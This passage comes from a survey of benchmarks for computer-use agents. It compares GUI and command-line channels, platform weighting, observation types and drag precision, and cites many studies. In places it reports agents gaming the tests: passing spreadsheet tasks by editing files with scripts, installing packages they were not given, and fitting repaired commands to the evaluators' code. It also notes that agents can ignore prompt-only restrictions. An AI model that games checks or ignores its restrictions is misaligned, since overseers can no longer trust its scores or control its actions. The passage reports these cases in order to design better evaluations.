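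Training seems the best explanation for the reversed rankings, and length probably adds to the gap on macOS. The iOS gap is harder to explain. A benchmark could test desktop systems more cleanly by giving agents the same files and requests in LibreOffice, GIMP and Thunderbird, which all run on Linux, Windows and macOS. Any remaining gap would come from the operating system or from how well the model has learned to use it.

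### Tasks that span devices

In OS-Omni's 12 desktop-and-phone workflows, the phone appears in a window on the desktop. The agent edits a file on the phone, moves it to the desktop, builds a document from it in LibreOffice and sends results back. The evaluator checks both devices, and an agent that tries to control the phone by typing commands fails the task. Opus completed 10 of the 12, the same rate as people, but each workflow is worth 8.3 percentage points, so a couple of lucky runs would change the comparison.

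The shared window simplifies the job because the agent sees both devices on one screen and uses one mouse and keyboard. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng et al., 2026) keeps the devices separate. At each step t, the agent chooses a device d_t and an action a_t that the device accepts. An Android phone accepts taps, a Linux desktop also accepts commands, and a simulated smart home responds only to explicit queries. In one task, the agent reads a verification code on one phone, finds a contact on another, and submits a form in a desktop browser. The task succeeds only if every device ends in the right state.

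The suite has 6,140 tasks. Li and colleagues tested five agent systems on a fixed set of tasks, and the best system completed 12.5% of them. About 28.7% of the failed runs met at least one of the conditions. Some agents confused the source device with the destination, and others stopped because their latest action had worked, even though another device still lacked its part of the result.

Li and colleagues built their phones and desktops on AndroidWorld and OSWorld, where agents now do well on single-device tasks, so the 12.5% score suggests that coordinating devices is itself hard. A suite that only adds up separate phone and desktop scores would not measure this difficulty. The difference between 12.5% and Opus's 83.3% doesn't measure the effect of the shared window, because the models and tasks differ too.

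### What phone suites add

A phone holds much of what an assistant would need to know about its owner. *iOSWorld* simulates such a phone with 26 purpose-built apps that share the data of one invented user, Jordan Avery of San Francisco. For example, a Chipotle order in the delivery app also appears as a charge in the bank app and a receipt in the mail app. Of the 133 tasks, 27 use one app and 60 use between two and eight. The other 46 require the agent to infer something that isn't stated in any app, such as Jordan's most common route, before it can book a ride along it.

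Using screenshots alone, Opus 4.6 completed 70.4% of the single-app tasks, 20.0% of the multi-app tasks and 8.7% of the tasks about Jordan's habits. With the accessibility tree, it completed 36.7% of the multi-app tasks and 54.3% of the habit tasks. The model apparently had less trouble working out the habits than getting through enough screens to see the evidence. Using screenshots alone, it averaged 49.4 steps on the habit tasks, and the limit was 50.

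Sui and colleagues instead used real commercial apps on physical phones with accounts already logged in. They chose 94 apps using download rankings and active-user figures, and wrote 350 tasks. Some requests are precise, such as ordering a particular class of car between two places, and others are as vague as "play something funny". Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 62.0%. Gemini 3 Pro completed 63.0% of the tasks that needed at most one app but 41.9% of those that needed more.

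Real apps have updates, advertisements and personalised feeds, which mock apps have only if their makers think to add them. Apps built by one team are also likely to resemble each other more than apps from 18 separate companies. AndroidDaily clearly gives a more realistic picture of what an agent will meet on someone's phone.

Researchers have less control over live apps. The apps keep changing, as live websites do, so Sui and colleagues treat their success rates as a snapshot. Their task rules are also partly meant to stop agents from completing irreversible actions such as final payments, so that tests don't spend real money. OS-Omni lets agents complete such actions. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five confirmed travel bookings but duplicated one and left one out. Users would mind these mistakes most, and a test that stops before the payment can't catch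 them. A shared benchmark probably needs mock applications for the main score and a smaller set of live apps to check whether agents rank the same on them.

### Languages

An interface in another language is in some ways another platform, since the words, the script and sometimes the whole layout change. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) has 202 tasks in 30 applications, 28 of them exclusive to macOS. For 171 of the tasks, both the instructions and the interface are available in English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Russian. The other 31 depend on iMovie, which has no Arabic version, or Xcode, which is only in English.

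Across six agents, the average success rate fell from about 19.3% in English to 13.8% in Arabic, a relative drop of 28.8%. The losses varied widely. On tasks in system settings and menus, OpenAI's agent dropped from 41.4% in English to 13.8% in Arabic, which runs from right to left. Over all tasks, the same agent did better in Russian (39.2%) than in English (33.3%). Agents did even worse when the instruction was in one language and the interface in another.

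Those agents date from early 2025, and current ones may have closed the gap. Few later suites could show whether they have. *WindowsWorld* (2026) gives instructions in more than one language but acknowledges that its environment was designed mainly for an interface in a single language. *MPR-GUI* (2025) has matching iOS and Android screens in six languages, including Thai and French, but only as static images. Adding languages to an existing suite is fairly easy. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the instructions, checked the translations by translating them back, and made a copy of each starting state in every language.

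### Does a browser copy of Blender test 3D software?

Blender is a free professional program for 3D modelling and animation. OS-Omni runs Blender itself on its three desktop systems, but three of its web tasks use OpenBlender, a browser copy. Whether those web tasks count as coverage of 3D software depends on what makes such software hard to use.

A task in Blender may be difficult because of the work itself or because of the program's interface. The work requires an agent to understand that a scene has objects, lights and a camera, and to plan changes to them in a sensible order. A copy of Blender can require all of that, and its makers can reset it exactly and read the finished scene from its records. But the real program has a crowded interface with many modes, and the same key does different things depending on where the pointer is. A copy has only the functions its makers wrote, which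 are likely to be close to the ones the tasks need, so an agent has far fewer ways to get lost.

The second answer seems right for Blender, because people who ask for help with Blender need an agent that can operate that program. It is less convincing for banks, because every bank has its own website and an agent has to handle ones it has never seen. An invented bank is therefore a reasonable sample, and OpenBank can count as coverage of online banking. OpenBlender should count as coverage of a simple 3D editor, but not of Blender.

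Running the real program doesn't guarantee a demanding test either. One of OS-Omni's Linux tasks has the agent open a prepared scene in Blender, choose a render engine and set the image size to 1800 by 1800. Much of this task is filling in a settings panel, and a harder task in a copy could require more 3D skill. A list of application names therefore describes coverage poorly, so a benchmark should also list the functions its tasks use. It could also test its copies by giving agents the same tasks in the copy and the original and comparing the results. OS-Omni already has both versions of Blender, though three tasks would be too few to draw a conclusion.

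### Usage, economic value or equal weights

Any average over applications gives each one a weight, even if nobody chose it. OS-Omni has as many Linux tasks as Windows tasks, although Windows has 60.8% of worldwide desktop traffic, macOS 14.76% and Linux 3.16%, according to StatCounter figures for March 2026 that Shen and colleagues cite. On phones, Android has 67.46% and iOS 32.27%, but *iOSWorld* notes that iOS has 58–60% in the United States. The table weights the OS-Omni scores by these shares, using 59% for iOS in the United States.

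| Average (%) | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three desktop systems, equal weights | 77.6 | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| Three desktop systems, by world traffic | 78.5 | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| Two phone systems, equal weights | 73.9 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Two phone systems, by world traffic | 73.4 | 68.5 | 62.9 |
| Two phone systems, by US usage | 74.1 | 57.9 | 51.3 |

On desktops, weighting by traffic widens the gap between people and the best model from about 9 points to 14. On phones, Opus trails people by 5 points when scores are weighted for the world's users and by 16 when they are weighted for Americans, though its abilities are the same in both cases.

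Weighting tasks by app usage is meant to make a score predict how often an agent will succeed for an ordinary user. Sui and colleagues write more tasks for apps that people open more often, so four apps (the video editor CapCut, the photo editor Meitu, and the social apps rednote and Douyin) appear in about a third of the tasks. But the time people spend in an app doesn't measure how much they want help with it. Many people who watch short videos every day would never delegate that to an agent, but they might gladly delegate a tax form they see once a year.

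Weighting by economic value addresses this by counting what the work is worth, for example by multiplying the hours of paid work done in a program by the wage. An accounting package with few users could then outweigh a popular music app. This is the natural choice for employers and for anyone forecasting how agents will affect jobs. *WindowsWorld* tends toward this approach, since 78% of its tasks are professional work across several applications, and the best agents completed about 20% of them when it came out in April 2026. But wages leave out unpaid uses. For a blind person who can't easily use a shopping app, an agent that orders groceries may matter more than one that formats slides, yet ordering groceries would get almost no weight.

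Equal weights need no data and are hard to manipulate. They suit a researcher who wants to know whether an agent's skill is general, because a weak result on a rare platform counts as much as one on a common platform. But they depend on how the benchmark divides platforms. Apple's two systems make up a third of OS-Omni's single-platform tasks because macOS and iOS count separately, and their share would fall if the benchmark split Linux into several distributions.

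No weighting of platforms and applications is neutral, but a benchmark can leave the weights until after its tasks are written. Pollsters often interview more people from a small group than its share of the population warrants, so that they can measure the group, and then correct for this when they compute the national figure. A benchmark can do the same by writing enough tasks for every platform and every important kind of application, publishing the result for each, and applying weights afterwards. OS-Omni's equal allocation allows this for platforms, which made the table above possible. AndroidDaily's allocation makes it harder, because some apps have only one or two tasks, too few for a meaningful score.

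## Screen, command line or both

In one OSWorld task, an agent must fill every blank cell in a table with the value from the cell above, in a spreadsheet the user has open. The agent can find out which file is open and edit it on disk with a short Python script, without touching the spreadsheet program. It passes the final-state check if the file contains the right values. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed OSWorld, notes that the scoring doesn't penalise this approach. It is unclear whether passing the task this way demonstrates GUI skill.

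An agent's interaction channel is the way it reaches an application. One channel is the graphical interface. Another is the command line, where the agent types text commands or runs programs it has written, then reads the text output. A third is a programming interface, a set of functions that other software can call, such as a function that adds a sheet to a workbook. An agent can mix these channels within a single task.

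Besides speed, the channels differ in feedback and risk. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that a command returns an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, while a GUI agent has to work out from a picture whether its click had any effect. But commands tend to have larger consequences that are harder to undo.

### Getting the work done and operating the interface

Whether the script counts as a success depends on what the benchmark measures, as with the hotel booking that GPT-5.5 sent to a website's internal address. The script gets the work done, but it doesn't show whether the agent can operate the interface, because an agent that is excellent with a mouse may still have taken the quicker route. Some exam boards handle the same problem in mathematics by setting one paper with a calculator and one without.

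Most users only want the task done, but skill with the graphical interface matters because some software offers no other way in. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists old company software in finance and healthcare, industrial control systems and closed commercial programs. It repeats an estimate that 60–80% of enterprise workflows are reachable only through graphical interfaces, but that figure comes from a 2018 source and may be too high now. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent find, adapt or write command-line tools for 16 desktop programs. Doing the same for a hospital's locked-down records system would be much harder.

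The script also has a practical weakness, because the spreadsheet is still open and its window may keep showing the old values. A user who then saves from that window could overwrite the agent's edits. A check that reads only the file would not detect the stale window. Shi and colleagues had to build adapters that refresh such windows after a command changes a file.

### OSWorld without the screen

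Epoch AI judged that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, where users type commands, and that scripts can replace much of the intended GUI work in another 30%. Some of these tasks are meant to be done this way, such as one in which the user asks the agent to force-quit a frozen program from the command line. An agent restricted to a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI found that some models installed Python packages even though their set-up included no code tools.

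In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the screen matters by running GPT-5.5 in two ways on the same OSWorld tasks and test machine. One agent saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. The other saw no pixels and worked through commands and code, including an automation interface for the browser. An AI judge with access to the live machine decided whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted, and the researchers audited its verdicts.

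The agent without vision completed 79.1% of the tasks and took an average of 14.3 steps, while the agent with vision completed 77.3% and took an average of 29.0.

| Application | Command line (%) | Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| VS Code (programming) | 82.6 | 72.7 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 73.3 | 78.6 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3 | 87.0 |
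| Several applications together | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| All tasks | 79.1 | 77.3 |

Surprisingly, the blind agent's largest lead was in GIMP, an image editor. A script can change pixels exactly, without searching through menus. The agent with vision did better in Writer and on tasks that join several applications. These differences rest on only about four tasks in GIMP and two in Writer, so another run might well change which agent leads.

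The overall lead of 1.8 points is also too small to mean much. The judge accepted any route that served the user, including some file-based solutions that OSWorld's own evaluators miss, and it could give the vision agent too little credit on impossible tasks. The step counts are only roughly comparable, since one counts model calls and the other counts turns of mouse and keyboard use. But the main result doesn't depend on which agent scored higher. If an agent that can't see the screen does as well as one that can, an OSWorld score published without saying whether the agent used the screen, the command line or both is no evidence that it can use a screen, though a score from a screen-only run still is.

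Phones are similar. As reported earlier, the command line is sufficient for more than 85% of the tasks in AndroidWorld and MobileWorld. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* found that the rest mostly involve things like copying a receipt from a photo, drawing freehand or recording sound.

The same study argues that GUI suites also leave out requests that are awkward on a touchscreen, such as finding out who sent a text during yesterday's meetings. On 45 task types chosen for this reason, command-line agents completed 60.7–68.9% and GUI agents 22.2–33.3%. That gap exaggerates the effect of the interface, because the GUI agents were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the command-line agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7.

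### The same tasks through each channel

A cleaner comparison needs the same tasks, starting states and checks for both channels. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison in *GUI vs. CLI*, with 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, covering 12 kinds of work. They started from the tasks of *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another desktop benchmark, and rewrote step-by-step instructions as goals, without specifying how to reach them. They also removed tasks that made sense through only one channel, added others for balance, and checked the result by hand.

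GUI agents received screenshots and could use only the mouse and keyboard. They could not open a terminal or a macro editor, even by clicking on it. Command-line agents had to work through CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each application, which Zhou and colleagues call skills. These agents could read files but could not change them with their own scripts, so the solution in the spreadsheet example would have broken the rules. If no suitable command existed, the agent had to declare the task infeasible.

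The best GUI agent, GPT-5.4, met every requirement on 59.1% of tasks. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did so on 48.2%, but it was faster, taking 188 seconds per task compared with 456 for the GUI agent. The two agents use different models, but the gap in success rate is larger when the model is the same. GPT-5.4 dropped from 59.1% to 24.3% when it had to use the commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 55.9% to 24.3%.

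Zhou and colleagues then examined how much of the shortfall came from missing commands. They listed every item that the evaluators check and looked for a command that could reliably produce it. The original collection covered only 37.6% of the items. Codex repaired or added commands until every item was covered. When the same GPT-5.5 agent tried the tasks again, its score rose to 69.3%.

| Full completion (%) | GUI, GPT-5.4 | Original commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
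|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Audio | 73.5 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Documents | 51.3 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Notes and references | 42.9 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| Game development | 84.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

Zhou and colleagues call 69.3% an upper bound because Codex used the evaluators' code to repair the commands. It could see what the test would check and wrote commands to produce exactly that. A company that deploys an agent has no such list of checks, so it can't expect tools that fit its work this closely. The figure estimates how well the agent would do if its commands covered everything in the test, and nobody has shown that the repaired commands would help on new tasks.

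It isn't a strict ceiling, though, because a better set of commands might do better still. Scores for spreadsheets and documents fell after the repair, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the new commands were harder to use. Even with every item covered, the agent failed almost a third of the tasks, so having the right commands isn't enough.

How well each channel does on a kind of work depends on how it represents the task. In one task, agents had to draw a four-page diagram with named boxes and connectors. GUI agents ran out of steps with most of it undrawn, while command-line agents created the pages and boxes directly. In another, agents had to add four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity. GUI agents did this through the program's menus, but the original commands did not reliably save the labels in the project.

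Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GUI agents fail because they don't know the menus. They gave GPT-5.4 written steps for 176 tasks, including menu paths and dialogs. The agent worked about 20% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Knowing the steps evidently isn't enough if the agent loses track of its state or clicks in the wrong place.

The study is the best controlled of its kind, but its command-line result reflects CLI-Anything as much as the command line itself. Wei and colleagues ran a looser comparison on 343 OpenComputer tasks, where the command-line agent could also write Bash and Python scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67.2% of the tasks from the command line, at 141 seconds per task, and 73.0% through the GUI, at 622 seconds. In the matched study, the same model's command-line score was almost 24 points below its GUI score. The two sets of tasks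 aren't identical, but the matched study's ban on scripts probably explains a good part of its larger gap.

Even when both channels share an evaluator, it can favor one of them. One task asks the agent to add a sphere to a FreeCAD document and label it "Planet". When a person does this through the menus, FreeCAD gives the object the internal name "Sphere" by default. A command-line agent created the object with "Planet" as its internal name, and the checks for the sphere failed because they looked for "Sphere". Zhou and colleagues count this as the agent's error, but the instruction never mentioned an internal name, so the failure seems at least partly due to a check written with GUI users in mind. Other tasks favor the command line. For example, a Zoom task lists the settings to change by their configuration-file names, which are of little help to an agent looking at Zoom's menus.

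### What an extra channel adds

Outside experiments, agents can usually use more than one channel. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) let agents on OSWorld choose at every step between a GUI action and one of 158 tools. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Installing an extension in VS Code, for example, takes at least four GUI steps but only one tool call.

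With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 40.1% without the tools and 43.3% with them, and its average attempt shortened from 24.7 steps to 20.1. OpenAI's o3, which was much weaker with the GUI, rose from 12.8% to 25.2%. These models are now old, but it makes sense that the weaker one gained more, since an agent that clicks badly benefits more from avoiding clicks.

Jia and colleagues also wanted to measure whether agents choose well. Reviewers judged that a tool would make the work more efficient in 250 of the 361 tasks. The tool invocation rate is then

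TIR = (n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g)

where N_t is the number of tasks in which a tool helps and n_t the number of those that the agent completed using a tool. N_g is the number of other tasks, and n_g the number of those it completed without one. The highest rate was Sonnet's 36.3%, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign that models still have trouble using tools.

The formula doesn't quite support that reading, because a failed task lowers the rate whatever channel the agent chose. Sonnet completed only 43.3% of tasks, so its rate could not have been higher than that. About 84% of its successes (36.3/43.3) came through the expected channel, which suggests that its choices were fairly good and that it lost most of the missing points by failing tasks. A benchmark that scores the choice of channel should separate poor choices from failed tasks.

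Scores also depend on which tools an agent is given, so two agents with different tools are not taking quite the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of tasks with a 15-step limit when it saw only the tools for the current application, but 15.5% when it saw all 158 tool descriptions. Some of the tools were also derived from the test's own tasks. Jia and colleagues took 72 working programs that o3 had written to solve OSWorld tasks and turned them into candidate tools. Two reviewers removed those that fitted only one task, so this problem is milder than with the repaired commands.

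Artificial Analysis tested the leading models with code after they had scored about 98% on its 52 office tasks using only screenshots. It gave them the same files and briefs but replaced the browser with tools to run code, view an image and end the task. Their scores rose by two or three points, and the cost fell to between a third and a half of what it had been in the browser. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. Some briefs still mentioned actions in the Office interface, such as Cut, which is unlikely to have helped the agents using code.

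When agents succeed this often through both the screen and the command line, cost is more informative than the score. For these tasks, a buyer would pay two or three times as much for an agent that clicks, and get slightly worse work. The saving depends on having the files, so it doesn't carry over to a booking site whose records the agent can't reach.

Extra channels can also distort a ranking. After training on mixed GUI and command-line work, Shi and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model scored 16.8 points higher on OSWorld than with GUI-only operation and needed 57% fewer steps. A reader who saw only the higher score could easily and wrongly credit it to better vision or more accurate clicking.

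### Tasks that need more than one channel

The second channel is only a convenience in most of these benchmarks, but each of WeaveBench's 114 tasks is designed to require both the GUI and commands or code within the same attempt. The tasks cover eight areas, including web development, 3D design and system administration. In one, an agent sees on a monitoring dashboard that a website is returning errors, edits the server's configuration file, and goes back to the dashboard to check that the errors have stopped.

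To apply this rule, Li and colleagues listed 19 basic operations that they consider possible through only one channel. For example, tracing a program's calls to the operating system needs the command line, while dragging a puzzle piece to pass a CAPTCHA needs the GUI. Every task includes at least one operation from each channel, and 50 tasks include at least two from each.

Some of these requirements come from the work itself and others from what the agent has to hand in. In one task, the agent had to bring 12 desktop settings into line with a policy. It sensibly changed most of them with commands and used the GUI mainly to take the screenshots required as evidence. Every task requires the agent to hand in material that involves two of the 19 operations, writing structured data and looking at a rendered screen. In 11 tasks, these two operations are the only reason to use both channels.

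Li and colleagues tested the rule by removing channels. They used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, and an AI judge that examines the whole attempt.

| Tasks passed (%) | Both | Command line only | GUI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 18.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Opus gained 31.6 points over its better single channel on WeaveBench, whereas Sonnet gained 3.2 on OSWorld-MCP. This is good evidence that agents can't do well on WeaveBench with commands alone. The GUI-only results are much weaker evidence, because screenshots overflowed the models' context (the limited amount of text and images they can take in at once) before the tasks ended. A harness that discards old screenshots, as WebVoyager's does, might have produced a higher score. The 1.8% score therefore doesn't show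 how many tasks are impossible through the GUI, since an agent could run out of context on a task it could otherwise do.

### Forbid, record or require

A shared benchmark can restrict agents to one channel, allow all channels and record which ones they use, or include tasks that require several.

Restricting an agent to one interface gives the clearest evidence of its skill with that interface, which matters to someone with old, closed software. But it also penalises the agent for working sensibly, and the result may be a poor guide to how the agent performs once it is free to use a script. The boundary is also hard to draw. Under the matched study's rules, a GUI agent may type into the application's own window but may not open a macro editor. A long formula in a cell would presumably be allowed, although it is also a kind of code.

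A ban needs enforcement as well. Zhou and colleagues relied on instructions in the prompt, which an agent can ignore. Building the restriction into the environment is safer, and the office study did this by giving the models a browser but no direct access to the files.

Another way is to choose tasks that a script can't shorten. In *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents rotate part of an image until it lines up with the rest. The direction and amount that a given mouse movement turns it vary between attempts, so the agent has to move the mouse, see what happens and adjust. Such tasks test visual interaction well, but they resemble only a small part of what people do with software.

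Allowing both the screen and the command line comes closest to how people will use agents, and existing final-state checks can often score the results. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of how a benchmark could also report which interface an agent used. The agent divided its actions almost evenly between the GUI and the command line, and tended to use the GUI where the screen was both the means of control and the source of feedback. However, such a record wouldn't show whether an agent that used only the command line could also operate a GUI.

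A useful log of the channel also has to classify each call by what it does, because an agent can operate the GUI through the shell. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 took screenshots through a shell command 2.2 times as often as with the screenshot tool it had been given, and it used scripts to control the mouse, keyboard and windows another 521 times. GUI actions made up 33.9% of its calls when counted by tool name, but 62.9% when counted by what the calls did.

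Scoring the agent's choice of interface would be even harder, because someone has to decide which interface was right. *HybridCUA* (2026) includes this judgement in training by rewarding the agent for its choice of interface as well as for finishing the task. That is reasonable for a developer who wants short, cheap attempts. In a benchmark, the same judgement would lower the score of an agent that got the right result by a route the benchmark's makers did not prefer.

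Tasks that need several channels test whether an agent can carry what it saw on a dashboard into a configuration file and back, which the other two designs can miss. Agents also still have room to improve on these tasks. However, a low score doesn't show whether the agent failed at the GUI, the commands or the coordination. A task may also stop needing a program's window once the program gains a new command.

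For the main score, it seems best to run the same tasks twice, once with the agent blocked from everything but the screen and once with every channel open, and to publish both results with their costs. This doubles the number of runs but needs no new tasks. A smaller set in the style of WeaveBench could then test coordination between channels, preferably without tasks that need the screen only to produce a screenshot. The agent that filled the spreadsheet with a script would pass the open run, but in the screen-only run it would have to fill the same cells through the spreadsheet program.

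## What the agent sees and how it can act on the screen

Even agents that work only through the screen can receive very different information about it. Some tasks require dragging and swiping, while others need little more than clicking and typing.

### Screenshots, trees, page source and video

No observation shows the whole state of a computer. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) divides a desktop's state into what is visible, what applications keep hidden (such as the clipboard and unsaved changes), the files on disk, whether programs are running or frozen, and the context of the task. In a screenshot, a saved and an unsaved document may differ by a single character in the title bar.

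| Observation | What it reveals | What it hides or lacks | What a task then tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Layout, colours, pictures, text in view | Names and roles of controls, anything off-screen | Reading the screen and finding the exact place to act |
| Accessibility tree | Names and roles of controls, often their positions | Pictures and visual relationships; incomplete or missing in some programs | Choosing the right item from a list |
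| Page source | A web page's structure, including text out of view | How the page looks; exists only on the web | Understanding the page, or finding a way around it |
| Video | Changes between one action and the next | The same things as a screenshot | Noticing brief events and timing |

Dong and colleagues point out that a page's source can make explicit what the pixels obscure, but a screenshot keeps visual relationships that an accessibility tree leaves out.

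OS-Omni can supply screenshots, trees or both. Shen and colleagues used only screenshots in their experiments because every platform can provide them, while trees depend on the platform and the application. This makes the platforms easier to compare, but it leaves out information that an agent could often use on someone's own computer. A benchmark could use screenshots for the main comparison, then rerun the same tasks with only the tree added to measure how much worse the agent performs without it.

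Supplying the page source is riskier if the benchmark is meant to test use of the screen because, as with the hotel booking, an agent that has the source may not need the page at all.

Agents rarely get video, so they miss anything that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. None of OS-Omni's observation modes includes video or sound, so the suite can't test whether an agent notices a brief pop-up or hears an alert.

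### Which physical actions the suites need

| Action | What it demands | Place in the major suites |
|---|---|---|
| Click or tap | One correct place | Common everywhere |
| Typing and shortcuts | The right keys, with the right field selected | Common everywhere |
| Drag or swipe | A correct start and end | Allowed in OSWorld, AndroidWorld and OS-Omni; rare in web tasks |
| Continuous adjustment | Stopping at an exact value | Possible as a drag, but few tasks check for an exact value |
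| Multi-touch gesture | Two or more fingers at once | OS-Omni lists touch gestures; OSWorld has only a mouse and keyboard |
| Timed action | Acting at the right moment on a moving display | Agents can wait, but most screens hold still |
| Speech | Talking to the software | Not in the action lists of OSWorld, AndroidWorld or OS-Omni |

A suite can list an action that none of its tasks require. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to label the interactions required by 15,700 tasks from WebArena, WebVoyager, Mind2Web and an older shopping suite. Only 0.3% of the 52,000 labels were for dragging, and none were for drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell.

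By contrast, when Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing office work on Linux, drags made up 11.1% of the actions they kept and clicks 70.8%. The figure for drags isn't directly comparable with the one for the web suites, because one counts single actions and the other counts kinds of interaction. Web pages also probably need fewer drags than office programs. Still, an agent could do very well on the web suites while being nearly unable to drag.

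Bout, Langevin and Riochet (2026) found in *DragOn* that 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks and 96 of 116 AndroidWorld tasks need at least one drag. The AndroidWorld figure is high partly because opening an app often takes a vertical swipe. On OSWorld, the drags mostly select cells, highlight text or resize things. The OSWorld count assumes that the agent uses the mouse, since it could also select cells with a keyboard shortcut or a script.

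### Drags and exact settings

DragOn tests four kinds of drag on still screenshots: highlighting text, selecting cells, resizing or rotating objects, and moving sliders. The model gives a start point and an end point. In one example, it has to highlight the letters "cem" inside the word "December". Claude Opus 4.7 did best among the existing models with 27.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 25.7%. Opus got 57.2% of the sliders right but only 7.6% of the text highlights.

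DragOn's scoring is sometimes stricter than the task requires. When someone widens a picture by dragging its side handle, the height at which they release the mouse doesn't matter, but DragOn accepts only releases within a small box around one standard end point. When Bout and colleagues loosened the tolerance, GPT-5.4's score on resizing and rotation rose from 20.0% to 26.4%, so strictness explains only some of the failures.

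Lack of training probably explains much of the rest. According to *Beyond Clicking* (2026), developers train most grounding models only to click, and some models that supposedly support other actions never produced a valid drag. Bout and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter open model on their own drag data, which raised its score from 2.3% to 35.3%. The training and test examples came from the same generators, so the gain is larger than it would be on unfamiliar software.

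Setting a control to an exact value is harder than finding it. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,209 screenshots from desktops, phones and the web, covering 23 types of control. For each screenshot, the model gives one point to show where the control is and another to show where to act. If a volume slider is at 45.2% and the user wants 77.7%, the second point has to fall in a box about 2% as wide as the screen.

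The best of eight models, UGround-7B, found the right control in 53.0% of cases but hit the exact setting in 22.8%. It located 82.1% of sliders and set none correctly. It located 96.7% of steppers, the plus and minus buttons that change a number, and set 80.0% correctly. A stepper's buttons stay in one place, but a slider has no visible mark for the required value.

Some of these results look wrong, however. On seven of the 23 control types, including dropdown lists and date pickers, every model in the breakdown scored zero even at locating the control. UGround found 95.7% of accordions (sections that fold open and shut), so it is hard to believe it couldn't find a single dropdown. Ji and colleagues attribute the zeros for dates, colours and dropdowns to the models, but a fault in the data or scoring seems more likely. The models are also old and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

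A still image also gives the model no chance to correct itself. On a working slider, an agent that lands on the wrong value can see the number and try again. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested live controls like this on MiniWeb, a set of 65 artificial websites, using ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models passed 12.4% of the drag tasks, compared with 38.0% for the next weakest skill. In 72% of the drag failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during the gesture or just after it. The test included only 17 drag tasks, and larger models may do much better.

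When MiniWeb's agents did set a slider exactly, they often used the arrow keys or typed the value, so those successes aren't evidence that they can drag. Six of the tasks ask for a drawn signature, and an agent that types the name instead has not done what the user asked.

### Controls the agent has to learn by using them

A drag is easier when the agent knows how the screen will respond. Lu and colleagues took that knowledge away in LatentGUIWorld, which has six short tasks in three pairs, with 150 test cases each. In the ordinary version of the Drag task, the agent moves a shape into a matching outline with a normal pointer. In the other version, the pointer stays in the centre of the screen and the view moves around it, as in a first-person game. The held shape then moves by

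shift = g × commanded movement

where g stays the same within a case but varies between cases. Nothing in the first screenshot gives its value. The agent has to make a movement, compare the screenshots before and after, estimate g, and scale the next movement to match.

The Ten-Choice task has ten identical items, each of which reveals a message when the pointer rests on it. Another version of the task has a moving view. Rotation, the image-turning task from the previous section, has two versions, one with the control on an inner ring and one with it on an outer ring.

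| Success (%) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | LatentLearner-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag, normal pointer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Drag, moving view | 2.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Ten-Choice, normal pointer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Ten-Choice, moving view | 56.0 | 1.3 | 40.7 |
| Rotation, inner ring | 65.3 | 32.7 | 11.3 |
| Rotation, outer ring | 56.7 | 16.7 | 11.3 |

Astra's perfect score with a normal pointer suggests that the newest models can handle simple drags, though moving a whole shape takes less precision than selecting three letters. Its score dropped to 2% even though the goal was the same. Lu and colleagues found that agents sometimes moved the pointer and pressed the button without first checking the result of the movement.

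Some of Astra's failures seem to come from habit. Lu and colleagues added two sentences to its instructions, telling it to explore first and explaining that the view was egocentric. On 50 cases of each task, its score rose from 56% to 82% on Ten-Choice and from 2% to 22% on Drag. Astra still failed most of the Drag cases, so it also had trouble using what it saw.

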